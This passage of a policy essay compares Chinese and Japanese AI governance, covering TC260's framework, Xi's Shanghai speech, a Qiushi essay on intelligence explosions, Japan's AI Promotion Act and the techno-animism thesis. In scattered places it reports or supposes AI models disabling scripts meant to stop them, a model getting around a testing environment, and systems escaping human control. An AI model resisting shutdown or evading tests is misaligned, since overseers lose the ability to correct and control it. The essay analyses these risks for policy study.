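| Control (*kongzhi*) | 4 | Twice of humans controlling AI; once of data quality; once of robot control algorithms |
| Loss of control (*shikong*) | 4 | Three times in or under the principle on preventing it, counting the contents page; once of a single robot |
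| Controllable (*kekong*) | 4 | Twice of regulatory trials, once of AI in general, once of interrupting models |

The English headings follow the same pattern. None contains "harmony", "people-centred" or "values", while one has "loss of control" and another "controllable".

Counts like these need care because a committee can pursue an idea without using the word, but here the context of the words supports the same conclusion. "People-centred" is part of a set phrase that officials had been using all summer, and no duty follows from it. "Values" appears because poor training data can upset a model's alignment. The nearest thing to harmony is "human-machine collaboration", one item in a list of technologies.

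The entry on robots is a better test, because the Confucian scholars in Song's account object to care robots. TC260 mentions nursing assistance and emotional companionship, and warns of injury, mistaken identity, emotional dependence, manipulation and unclear liability. A European or American regulator could adopt every item. The entry does not mention the duties of children, on which the Confucian objection depends.

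### Safety and security in one word

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety, roughly protection from accidents and faults, and security, protection from enemies. The word appears twice on the framework's cover, in the title, where the official translation is "safety", and in the committee's name, where it is part of "cybersecurity". It is also part of "national security" in the framework's first principle.

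In Chinese politics, *anquan* has an even broader meaning. Since 2014 Xi has promoted an "overall national security outlook" that covers the economy, culture, technology and many other areas, with political security as its foundation. Political security means, above all, the continued rule of the Communist Party. An official responsible for *anquan* may therefore have to deal with malfunctioning robots, foreign hackers and dissident essays.

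All of these concerns appear in 3.0. The refusal to shut down is a safety problem in the English sense. Several entries warn of models that produce "illegal information", and China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold core socialist values and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. TC260 also lists certain countries' export controls on chips and software as a supply-chain risk, which few readers would expect in a text labelled "AI safety". The day before 3.0 appeared, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI *anquan*.

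The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as either "safety" or "security", and each translation can mislead. A reader who sees an official Chinese "AI safety framework" may assume that all of it is about runaway machines and overestimate the agreement with safety researchers abroad, while a reader who sees "security" may think only of censors and spies. Both translations appear in English versions of Xi's Shanghai speech. In the official version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), Xi asks how to ensure "security" once algorithms take part in decisions. *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety".

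The broad political sense of the Chinese word *anquan* comes more from the Chinese state than from the characters, and it does not reflect a shared East Asian outlook. Japanese and Korean have the same word, as *anzen* and *anjeon*, but normally use it for safety and have separate terms (*anzen hoshō* and *anbo*) for the security of states. Comparisons between countries are therefore more reliable when they set aside the titles and look at what each provision protects, and from whom.

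### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave the speech on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference. Of the four questions he put to humanity, the first is the most relevant to the cultural claim: "How to get along with thinking machines?" The Chinese verb, *xiangchu*, is the ordinary word for getting along with colleagues or in-laws. A believer in a Confucian framing could reasonably point out that the question is about a relationship and assumes that it will last. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS sees in the speech a vision of people collaborating with machine intelligence that the leadership has developed over a decade.

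Xi says that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity". He wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "always under human control", and he asks for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Zeng would have to disagree with Xi about AI being a tool, because he regards future AI as a living being to which people will owe something, and people can't have obligations to a tool. Zeng has a better claim than Xi to be developing the philosophical traditions.

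Two months later, TC260 said in 3.0 that it was looking for correct answers to Xi's four questions. The wording of its principle on loss of control evidently comes from Xi, since it follows his sentence about monitoring, warning and human control clause by clause. The foreign ministry's 2023 initiative had already asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

Like *anquan*, "control" has several senses. Arcesati notes that in Chinese AI policy it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems running amiss, and calls the speech Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. In January he had raised loss of control with the Politburo, but about future technologies in general. She also mentions an essay that the Party's theory journal published the day before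 the speech, in which human control seems to include preserving people's own judgement and power in an age of AI. This concern is broader than superintelligence because it covers personal autonomy as well as machine autonomy.

Xi decorated the speech with sayings and images, as Chinese leaders usually do. The sources of the main ones are as follows.

- *The wise adapt.* "A man of wisdom adapts to changes," Xi quotes, and a man of knowledge acts by circumstances. The line corresponds to one in the *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, an account of a court debate in 81 BCE about the state's monopolies. An official defends the monopolies on the ground that a loyal minister does not change his late ruler's policies, nor a son his father's ways. The Confucian scholars answer him with this line, because they want the monopolies abolished.
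- *The single tree.* Xi introduces as a common saying the thought that one string makes no music and one tree no forest. The tree goes back at least to Cui Yin, a writer of the first century CE.
- *The garden of civilisations.* The wish that people should appreciate and share the beauty of every civilisation sounds ancient, but the sociologist Fei Xiaotong coined the phrase behind it in 1990. Fei's version ended with "great unity under heaven", an ideal from the *Book of Rites*.
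- *The fine steed.* Xi wants AI to gallop "with both speed and stability". The thousand-*li* horse is a stock image of talent, best known from an essay by Han Yu (768–824), who complains that ignorant keepers neither feed such horses properly nor know how to drive them.

Xi's fourth point, "advocate solidarity", also contains a classical allusion that is lost in the English. The Chinese calls for *hezhong gongji*, people of one heart crossing a river together. Its first character is the *he* of harmony, and its first half comes from the *Book of Documents*, one of the Confucian classics. The speech therefore does refer to harmony, in the sense of cooperation between governments. The Beijing principles of 2019 had used the word in much the same way.

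Xi's argument does not depend on any of these five references, and removing them would not change what he asks anyone to do. He demands human control on the grounds that AI carries risks. The string, the tree and the river crossing support international cooperation and a new organisation in Shanghai to promote it. The line from the *Discourses* supports rules that keep up with technology, which need no ancient authority, and the scholars who first used it were asking the state to control less. Only the horse concerns control, and that image assumes the rider already has it.

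### The intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally, under the byline Qing Yuan. After discussing deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan finds it "more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and a risk to human survival might even arise.

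In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, which would result from machines designing ever better machines. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, is a little looser. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst". But Qing Yuan says that AI may acquire goals of its own during this process and that people may not survive it, so Good's stronger meaning is more likely.

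How far the essay represents the leadership's view is disputed. jacquesthibs quotes Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as calling it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, and adds that others may take it as the journal's own view. The byline does not identify an office. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shortened version of the essay published on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November, repeats the passage word for word. This is evidence that the editors stood by it, but it shows little about what the Politburo has decided. The dispute matters less than it might because TC260 had already written in September about recursive self-improvement and risks to human survival. Qing Yuan linked the two through the idea of an AI that develops different goals.

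Qing Yuan's proposed remedies are less dramatic than the warning. They include safety red lines, monitoring and human control, but not slower development. Qing Yuan also recommends that states begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be good diplomacy, but it puts the gravest danger in the essay late on the agenda.

Culture plays a small part in the essay. Qing Yuan writes that differences in culture, social system and stage of development produce different views of AI ethics. In Qing Yuan's account, the United States and Europe start from the rights of the individual, while developing countries uphold the "dialectical unity" of individual rights and the public interest. A Confucian could have drawn the same contrast from the idea of the relational self, but Qing Yuan uses Marxist vocabulary and divides rich countries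 from poor ones rather than East from West. This makes Japan, South Korea and Singapore hard to place, because they are East Asian in culture but rich.

Some of the ideas about risk came from outside China, as an article by another writer for the same website shows. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), published in July after the Hugging Face break-in, asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the earth into paper clips to explain how a machine without malice could be dangerous. It cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that the risk is 10 to 20 per cent, as well as the scepticism of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The article mentions no Chinese philosopher, and the only Chinese authority it cites is Xi.

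Zhong Yan blamed the incident partly on America's preference for markets over safety. Soon afterwards, in August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a testing environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. That made it harder for Chinese officials to fear loss of control only in American systems, as Zhong Yan's criticism might suggest they do.

### A Chinese theory of superintelligence from European sources

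Standards documents leave officials little room to philosophise, so academic work is a fairer place to look for the influence of philosophical traditions. In June 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a report on artificial superintelligence for the same conference at which Xi spoke. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) describes superintelligence as a new kind of agent that will change the people who live with it, and rejects the view that it is a tool.

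Yang and colleagues' main idea is "spherical risk", which they take from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. He holds that people always live inside shared spaces, from the "bubble" of a mother and child to the "globe" of a nation. "Human subjects are not self-contained entities," Yang and colleagues write, "but beings molded by relational structures." They apply this idea to the case of an American who became attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and took his own life, and whose father is suing the company over his death. They argue that the usual method, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, cannot capture what happened because the relationship had been reshaping the man's judgement all along.

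This is very close to the relational self of the *Analects*, but they reached it through Sloterdijk and Heidegger. The rest of the theory also draws on Western sources. Thomas Hobbes supplies the contract by which people give up some liberty for safety, Goethe's *Faust* the warning that such bargains bring loss, and the American philosopher Thomas Scanlon an account of blame. In the chapters on risk, contract theory and human oversight, they do not argue from Confucius, Laozi or the Buddha. They cite living Chinese philosophers, such as Zhao Tingyang on events that change the way humans exist, but for ideas with no particular connection to the classics.

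The practical proposal is an "intelligent contract" between people and machines, which is meant to work like this:

1. The system monitors its interactions for situations that its existing rules do not cover.
2. It measures how much worse its predictions become there than those of a reference model. A rise above a set threshold counts as moral friction.
3. If two orders conflict, such as breaking down a door to save someone and respecting property, it marks both as valid and suspends action. Ordinary logic would break down here, so the researchers use one with four values, including "both".
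4. A committee of philosophers, lawyers and AI scientists, with some public participation, decides.
5. The decision becomes a new rule in the system.

Humans still make the final decision in Yang and colleagues' proposal, as they do in Xi's speech, although the proposal starts from the opposite view of what AI is. The third step is the weak point because a superintelligent agent would have to suspend itself whenever its rules required it, and TC260's box describes current models that disabled the script meant to stop them. The second step is also somewhat doubtful, since a system may predict a situation accurately and still act wrongly in it.

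Scholars raised among Confucian ideas might find Sloterdijk appealing, as a defender of the cultural claim could say, but their argument would look the same if they had simply read a lot of German philosophy, as many Chinese philosophers have. If anything, an international conference in Shanghai was an occasion to present a Chinese alternative.

### A change of mind, or an old habit?

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that Beijing's position on AI safety has shifted. She says that while Chinese models lagged, officials thought the safety of the most capable models could wait. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, officials are more proactive, partly because a country that wants to lead must address fears that others share. As evidence, Lu points out that Xi's speech gave risk a prominent place, whereas leaders' earlier remarks on AI left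 safety near the bottom. The sequence of frameworks supports her argument, since the 2024 framework described a future scenario and the one two years later described behaviour that had been reported. Official media's willingness to print cautious views also supports it. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published in February, carried an interview with Zeng by a *People's Daily* commentator under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

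Others see more continuity. The word "controllable" was in the 2019 principles and has been standard in Chinese AI policy since. CNA's version of the same Reuters report (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as "a powerful but governable technology". A state that has long tried to control the internet, the press and the economy would be expected to want to control AI too, whatever it believed about superintelligence. The timing also somewhat weakens Lu's explanation, because TC260 wrote its most lurid scenario in 2024, when Chinese models were still well behind.

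The two accounts are compatible if one treats the danger and the remedy separately. Officials describe a more specific and immediate danger than they did in 2019, but their remedy, monitoring by companies and the state under the name of control, has hardly changed. Arcesati doubts that Xi's speech shows concern about alignment as safety researchers use the term.

Open models test China's commitment to human control more severely than any speech. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and alter them. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safety mechanisms of such models and that nobody can repair every copy. A government that put human control before everything else would restrict their release. Yet Xi praised open source in the same speech in which he demanded that AI always stay under control. China probably supports open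 models because, as Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China says, free Chinese models are a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. She nevertheless expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

The framework can be explained without reference to Confucian thought. Reported incidents account for its new examples, foreign researchers for much of its theory, and state interest for both its stress on control and its exception for open models. When presenting version 2.0, a speaker quoted in China Daily described it as "further aligning with international norms", which would be an odd way to describe a framework based on native philosophy. Xi drew some vocabulary from the traditions, and the standards committee drew less. Respect for hierarchy may make Chinese officials readier to assume that someone should be in charge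 of machines, but engineers in other countries assume this too.

China may next pass a law on AI. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. If a law made developers withhold a model's weights after a failed safety test, Chinese companies would lose customers and the state would lose some influence abroad, so the law would be far better evidence of a change of mind than another warning.

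## Japan: human-centred principles and the idea of the machine as partner

Between 2019 and 2026, Chinese officials shifted their emphasis from harmony to the risk of losing control of AI. Japanese officials moved in roughly the opposite direction. Their first guidelines for AI developers, drafted in 2017, mention shutting systems down and disconnecting them from the network, whereas their documents from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about getting people to use AI at all. These documents mostly do not fit the explanation many writers give, that techno-animism leads the public to see machines as partners and so leaves the government little to regulate.

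### The official texts

A study group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote the 2017 draft. The law professor Souichirou Kozuka reviews its nine principles in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*. Under the principle of controllability, developers should test a system before anyone relies on it, and the group suggests in its comments human supervision and counter-measures such as shutdown or disconnection. This guidance is more concrete than anything in China's 2019 principles.

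The government as a whole followed in 2019 with the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, published by the Cabinet Office. The council behind them had 25 members, including people from Sony, Toyota, Hitachi, NTT Data and the University of Tokyo. None of the members had a listed post in philosophy or religion. Five of the 25 were also among the twelve experts listed in the minutes of a June 2026 meeting of the government's AI strategy panel.

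Parliament then passed the AI Promotion Act, whose full title, in the English version by Japanese Law Translation (2025), refers to promoting both the development and the use of AI. The first national plan under the Act was the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), and *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) followed seven months later.

| | 2017 draft | 2019 principles | 2025 Act | 2026 plan |
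|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | "Harmony", in the English | None | None | None; "culture and customs" beside language data |
| Human control | Supervision, shutdown, disconnection | People decide how to use AI | Nothing specific | People keep responsibility for decisions |
| Machine autonomy | Self-learning allowed if others can check it later | AI as a tool | No limits | Agents may run whole operations |
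| Catastrophic risk | No principle of its own | AI as a remedy for threats to survival | Not mentioned | Cyberattacks, terrorism, chains of malfunctions |

In the 2017 draft, people live "in harmony with AI networks", but the Japanese word is *kyōsei*, "living together" or symbiosis, not *wa*. The phrase therefore seems less close to China's human-machine harmony than it looks in English. *Kyōsei* has some religious history, since a Buddhist priest, Shiio Benkyō, built a movement around it in the 1920s. By 2017, though, most Japanese readers would have known the word from ecology and from corporate slogans (the camera maker Canon adopted it as its philosophy in 1988).

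The council's 2019 principles no longer had a separate heading for controllability. The council worried less about how machines might behave than about people becoming too dependent on AI or using it to steer others' behaviour. Both would threaten personal autonomy even if the AI did exactly what it was told. The principles do open with dangers to "the survival of humankind", but these are environmental damage, inequality and exhausted resources, which the council expected AI to help address.

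The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), which ministers adopted under the Act, mentions shutdowns as something an attacker might cause rather than as a safety measure. The headquarters asks operators to plan for keeping services running, which is sensible for a hospital whose scheduling system fails. It also asks developers to prevent "unintended operations", but gives no instructions for stopping a system that resists being stopped. Under its principle on human control, a human should make the final decision on the "scope and conditions" for using AI, but a machine could still decide everything within that scope.

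### What the Act requires

Parliament approved the Act on 28 May 2025, making Japan the second major economy in the Asia-Pacific with a comprehensive AI law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. Unusually for a technology law, businesses are to "endeavor" to make active use of AI and must cooperate with government measures (Article 7), and citizens are to endeavour to deepen their understanding of AI and their interest in it (Article 8). The state writes guidelines (Article 13), studies cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives guidance and advice (Article 16). The harms named in Article 3 are crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other damage to people's peaceful daily lives.

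The Act has no penalties, but laws on crime, copyright and privacy still apply and carry their own. Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, describes how officials can also apply pressure through guidance and public naming, and reports that lawmakers expected the Act to cover foreign companies as well.

Suppose a company in Tokyo finds that its new agent has been disabling the script meant to stop it. The Act does not require the company to report this, switch the agent off or delay a release. Officials could ask questions, and the company would have to cooperate. But Article 16 directs officials to cases where somebody used AI for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods and infringed citizens' rights. A well-meaning developer who is losing control of a system has no wrongful purpose, and the system may not harm anyone until it is too late for official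 advice to help.

The headquarters' guideline covers loss of control indirectly, by referring Japanese companies to the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries agreed on in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The code lists risks that developers should test for, including help with biological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The most serious warnings in Japan's guidance therefore come from an internationally negotiated text, and companies can choose whether to follow them.

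### From tool to decision-maker

In its 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office describes AI as becoming more than a tool and turning into "an entity capable of undertaking decision-making and execution for organizations and society". The office also says that "AI creating AI" has become possible, and lists it with better reasoning among recent advances. Two months later, China's standards committee asked whether people could still foresee where AI creating AI was going.

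Japan builds few of the most capable models, so self-improving AI is something that happens mainly in other countries' laboratories. This is a simpler explanation for that contrast than a cultural ease with machines. The sentences around the remark are about economic strength, defence and falling behind. Three months earlier, the governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) had described the same change, in which AI shifts "from a mere tool to an actor that carries out tasks". The expert it cites a few lines later is Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

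The plan covers more serious risks than the Act. These are large failures caused by chains of malfunctions, attacks in which an AI agent finds and exploits a weakness by itself, and terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. In response, the Cabinet Office wants technical standards for building "control functions" into models, and a much stronger AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests them. The first plan had already promised to double the institute's staff, using Britain's institute of about 200 people as the benchmark. Neither plan sets a threshold at which a developer would have to stop.

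The Cabinet Office has not settled how much a human must do. A footnote in the 2026 plan sets out three arrangements "currently being discussed". For a care home that uses an agent to write staff rosters, they would work roughly like this:

- *Human in the loop.* The manager takes part in the work itself, for instance by approving each roster.
- *Human on the loop.* The manager designs and monitors the process, and the agent writes and issues the rosters.
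- *Human in the lead.* The manager uses the agent as a tool and keeps the initiative in deciding what the rosters should achieve.

The choice matters more for machine autonomy than any principle in the plan. Work on civil liability already leans towards the second arrangement for some systems. The EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments March 2026* (2026) describes a proposal that distinguishes AI that supports a decision from AI that makes one. Where users should normally respect the output, their duty of care is to control the system as a whole, and they need not re-examine every result. That is realistic, because a person can't properly check a thousand outputs a day, but a fault in the monitoring could go unnoticed for a long time.

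The government has said it will re-examine the 2019 principles and keep reviewing the Act. If people were to lose the final say over some decisions, it would probably happen through a revision to either that few people outside the ministries read.

### The techno-animism thesis, step by step

The anthropologist Anne Allison made the term "techno-animism" known in *Millennial Monsters* (2006), a book about Japanese toys. Others have since stretched it into an explanation of robot policy, and some legal scholars repeat it, usually with a "perhaps", as a reason for Japan's preference for soft law. Spelled out, the argument goes:

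1. Shinto and Japanese Buddhism find spirit, or buddha-nature, in things as well as people.
2. Popular fiction carried this idea over to robots, which in Japan are friends and heroes.
3. The Japanese therefore trust robots and AI more than Westerners do.
4. A government whose citizens are not afraid can rely on voluntary guidelines.

Japanese practices that treat objects as having a spirit are well documented. Temples and shrines hold services for worn-out needles and old dolls, and since 2015 a Buddhist temple in Chiba has held funerals for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) that robots have buddha-nature. It is less clear why having a spirit should make an object safe. In a medieval Japanese tale, discarded household tools come to life and take revenge. Mori is better known for the "uncanny valley", his 1970 idea that a robot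 which looks almost human makes people uneasy. Affection for machines also does not require Shinto, since American soldiers have held funerals for bomb-disposal robots.

**Friendly robots in fiction.** Selected examples from fiction can make either Japan or the United States look friendly to robots. The usual Japanese examples are Astro Boy, whom Osamu Tezuka began drawing in the early 1950s, and Doraemon, a robot cat from the future. But Astro Boy's own maker sells him to a circus, and in one of the best-known Astro Boy stories a robot sets out to destroy the seven strongest robots on earth. *Ghost in the Shell*, which is also Japanese, is about hacked minds, and the friendly robot R2-D2 is American.

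Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, in *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude Towards Robots* (2007), gave 467 people from seven countries a 14-item questionnaire on negative attitudes to interacting with robots, to their influence on society, and to emotions in dealing with them. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The sample was far from representative, because about half of it came from universities and the other half from online communities of Aibo enthusiasts. The enthusiasts were more positive, so a country's score could partly reflect how many of its respondents were enthusiasts.

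People may also say what they think is expected of them. Karl MacDorman, Sandosh Vasudevan and Chin-Chang Ho tried to get around this in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2009), which compared staff at one American and one Japanese university. They used a questionnaire and implicit association tests, which time people as they sort words and pictures with two keys. Someone who sorts faster when robots share a key with unpleasant words, and humans with pleasant ones, probably links them that way in memory. The Japanese staff reported many more experiences with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more with humans and weapons more with robots. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that something other than attitude better explains why Japan adopted so many robots.

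Neither study shows much about today's AI, which differs from a robot dog, and newer surveys are more mixed. But the government's own view is hard to reconcile with the thesis. In its outline of the Act, Japan's Cabinet Office justified the law partly by stating that "Many citizens are concerned about AI", and one aim of the first Basic Plan is to "dispel public anxiety". KeAi's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, an October 2026 summary of a review by Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama, reports notably low public trust in AI. In their cross-national surveys, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on objective tests of AI knowledge but ranked lowest in confidence in their understanding.

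Even if the Japanese did trust machines, showing that this trust shaped policy would require evidence that drafters had relied on it. Kozuka looked for such evidence in the 2017 draft and found "no trace of such cultural aspects". Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and since October 2025 prime minister, had presented an early version to the G7 in 2016. Kozuka reasons that cultural elements would have been useless, or a hindrance, in a text meant for the world.

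According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the government signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024. A year later it had a law without penalties. The timing also makes it hard to attribute this shift to Shinto, which did not change during that year.

Factory robots are perhaps the best test, because Japan has lived with them longest. Since the 1980s, Japanese workplace rules have required employers to put fences or similar barriers around industrial robots that could endanger workers, and the law behind the rules carries penalties. Officials relaxed the requirement in 2013 for robots that can safely work beside people. So Japan, though supposedly at ease with robots, made binding rules where they could seriously injure people, as other countries did.

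### Who tells the story

The thesis fits poorly, but several anthropologists argue that it is common because the government and industry had reasons to promote it. Jennifer Robertson's *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018) examines Innovation 25, a 2007 plan from Shinzō Abe's first government that describes an imaginary family of 2025, the Inobes, who live with a household robot. Robertson sees this as a conservative picture of family life, in which robots help to look after the old and the household stays as it was, without immigrant carers. Selma Šabanović's *Inventing Japan's "Robotics Culture"* (2014) describes how roboticists present their machines as continuing older Japanese culture and so help to create the tradition they appeal to.

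James Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes a care home that tried out a lifting machine, the robot seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper. The machines made extra work, because staff had to move, clean, supervise and explain them, and the home largely stopped using them. If residents and carers had felt a special bond with robots, it should have shown there. However, one home is weak evidence about a whole country, and the machines were clumsy by present standards.

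A story that officials spread can still become true. For example, a child who grows up seeing household robots on school posters may come to trust them. That trust would be real, but government and advertising would have produced it by drawing on Shinto. Surveys by Bartneck's and MacDorman's teams, conducted after decades of such stories, did not find this trust.

### Labour shortage and the habits of ministries

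Officials themselves give a much more ordinary explanation, a shrinking population and too few workers. It appears on the opening page of the 2019 principles and throughout both Basic Plans. The EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments December 2025* (2025) traces the economy ministry's robotics strategy to the same problem. In July 2026 it was also the reason for an overhaul of AI rules that Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026). In *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society*, Darcie Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang (2026) find a similar eagerness in South Korea, China, Taiwan and Singapore, and link it to scarce labour in all of them. They expressly decline to call this an East Asian model. Their comparison also weakens the techno-animist explanation, since the other four places do not have Shinto.

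Both plans list long-term care among the fields where the state will promote AI. On paper, they therefore give more weight to the labour shortage, which favours using AI in elder care, than to Confucian family duty, which weighs against it.

A shortage of workers explains only why a government wants people to use AI. Such a government could still fine developers for unsafe products, on the theory that people use what they trust. To explain the lack of penalties, one has to look at how Japanese ministries work. In the preface to the *AI Guidelines for Business*, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2026) say they chose soft law because AI can make up for missing workers, legislation is slower than the technology, and detailed obligations might hold back innovation. The economy ministry had already consulted industry in 2021 and decided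 that binding rules across all uses of AI were unnecessary for the time being.

Soft law has more force in Japan than the name suggests. In administrative guidance, officials recommend a course of action and companies usually follow it, although no law compels them to. Other reasons for compliance, according to KeAi's summary, are a corporate culture that emphasises compliance and reputation, and close ties between ministries and organised business. This involves a kind of trust between officials and firms, which can exist even in a country whose citizens distrust AI.

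Such guidance avoids open conflict, and may partly be a product of *wa*. But after the war the ministries also controlled licences, import permits and access to credit, so a company that ignored a suggestion could expect to be penalised later. If companies follow guidance because of this leverage rather than *wa*, a developer in California that needs little from Tokyo will follow it less reliably. That is a serious gap for a country that depends heavily on foreign models. Wang and Yokoyama see a related weakness in voluntary compliance, which offers little protection against rare events with very large effects. A firm that cares about its reputation will correct a biased hiring tool after a call from the ministry, but that concern does little to prevent a kind of accident that nobody has yet seen.

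### Buddhist chatbots, a wider "we" and life after the singularity

Japanese thinkers have also applied the traditions to AI directly, mostly outside government. In 2021 a team at Kyoto University under Seiji Kumagai, a scholar of Buddhism, presented BuddhaBot, a chatbot that answers personal questions with passages from early Buddhist scripture. It worked by matching:

1. The team turned scripture into a store of questions and answers.
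2. A user typed in a worry.
3. A language model found the stored question closest to it in meaning.
4. The bot returned the answer that belonged to that question.

A monk could in principle read every answer that such a system would give. The replies were often cryptic, however, because the relevance of an ancient Indian saying to a quarrel at the office may not be obvious. BuddhaBot Plus, from 2023, therefore passes the scripture to ChatGPT, which adds an interpretation. Like most developers, Kumagai's team gave up some control to make the bot far more useful, since nobody can check all of its new answers in advance.

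Buddhism supplies the content here but not the method of control. That content raises a particular danger, since a person in distress may defer more readily to a machine that answers in the Buddha's name than to a search engine. The 2019 principles warn against that kind of dependence. The *Kālāma Sutta* also does so, in a way, when the Buddha tells villagers not to accept a teaching merely because it is in scripture or comes from their teacher.

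Yasuo Deguchi, a philosopher at the same university, proposes a more ambitious idea, "Self-as-We", which builds on East Asian accounts of the self, including Daoist and Zen ones. He argues roughly that nobody can perform even a simple bodily action alone. To ride a bicycle, I need the bicycle, the road, gravity and the people who made and repaired things. A system of many agents therefore performs the action. I am one member of this "we", and I entrust myself to the others. Since things already belong to the "we", an AI can belong to it too. In *AI Shin'yū-ron* (2023), a book on AI as a close friend, Deguchi prefers fellowship with machines to a master-slave relationship.

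It is doubtful that something is an agent just because an action depends on it. I cannot ride without gravity, but that doesn't make gravity an agent. Deguchi can answer that he uses "agent" in a broad sense, for whatever an action depends on. But then belonging to the "we" doesn't by itself give a machine any claim to be treated as a fellow, which was the argument's interesting conclusion.

Self-as-We usefully corrects the assumption that a single person controls a large AI system, but it is an incomplete guide to human control. Such a system depends on engineers, data, power stations and users, so a regulator who looks for one person in control will often not find one. But somebody who entrusts herself to a bicycle still has a brake. Deguchi's picture needs an equivalent, a rule for when members may withdraw their trust and who can then stop the machine. It also makes responsibility hard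 to assign, because if "we" caused an accident, each member can blame the others. The Cabinet Office has the same worry about agents when it writes of "the blurring of the locus of responsibility".

The telecoms group NTT, once the state telephone monopoly, took up the idea and has funded years of philosophical work on it. It researched Self-as-We jointly with Deguchi and made it the basis of its sustainability charter in 2021. In 2023 its chairman, Jun Sawada, joined Deguchi in founding the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy. The charter's aims are coexistence with nature, prosperity for all people and cultures, and well-being. Many companies that have not worked with a philosopher have adopted much the same aims, and none of the three settles who may switch off an AI system. A network operator also has an obvious commercial reason to promote the idea that people exist through their connections.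 In NTT's case the tradition has supplied vocabulary and perhaps some real conviction among managers, but there is no sign yet that it has altered a decision about AI control.

Hiroshi Yamakawa goes furthest in questioning whether people can keep control of AI, and he draws least on tradition. He is an AI researcher who chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, which aims to build general AI modelled on the brain, and he sat on the council that wrote the 2019 principles. His programme of "post-singularity symbiosis" starts from the possibility that superintelligence will arrive and that people will not be able to control it permanently. Yamakawa wants researchers to prepare for the time after the singularity, the point at which AI outgrows human understanding, by analysing what goals a superintelligence would be likely to have, guiding its development towards values that leave room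 for humanity, and helping people to adapt, which may include changing some of their own values.

Zeng Yi also speaks of symbiosis, but he keeps red lines and leaves the final decision to humans. Yamakawa plans for the case where both safeguards have failed. Critics can object that this planning makes failure more likely, because a government told that people can live well after losing control of AI may try less hard to keep it. But people insure their houses without wanting a fire. The objection still has some force against the research on guidance. That research has to succeed while people can still influence the system, so it competes for time and money with work on keeping control.

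Yamakawa's premises are forecasts about technology, and an American researcher who shared them could propose the same programme. "Symbiosis" is again *kyōsei*, which the 2017 draft used to describe people living with AI networks that they could still shut down.

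## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed a binding AI law five months before Japan passed one without penalties. Writers often call South Korea the most Confucian society in East Asia because its kings made Confucianism the state orthodoxy for five centuries, so this order is a little surprising. In *Analects* 2.3, Confucius warns that people governed by regulations and punishments will evade them without shame, while people led by virtue and ritual will correct themselves. A government that followed this advice would rely on moral guidance, as Japan's largely does.

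### The 2020 ethics standards

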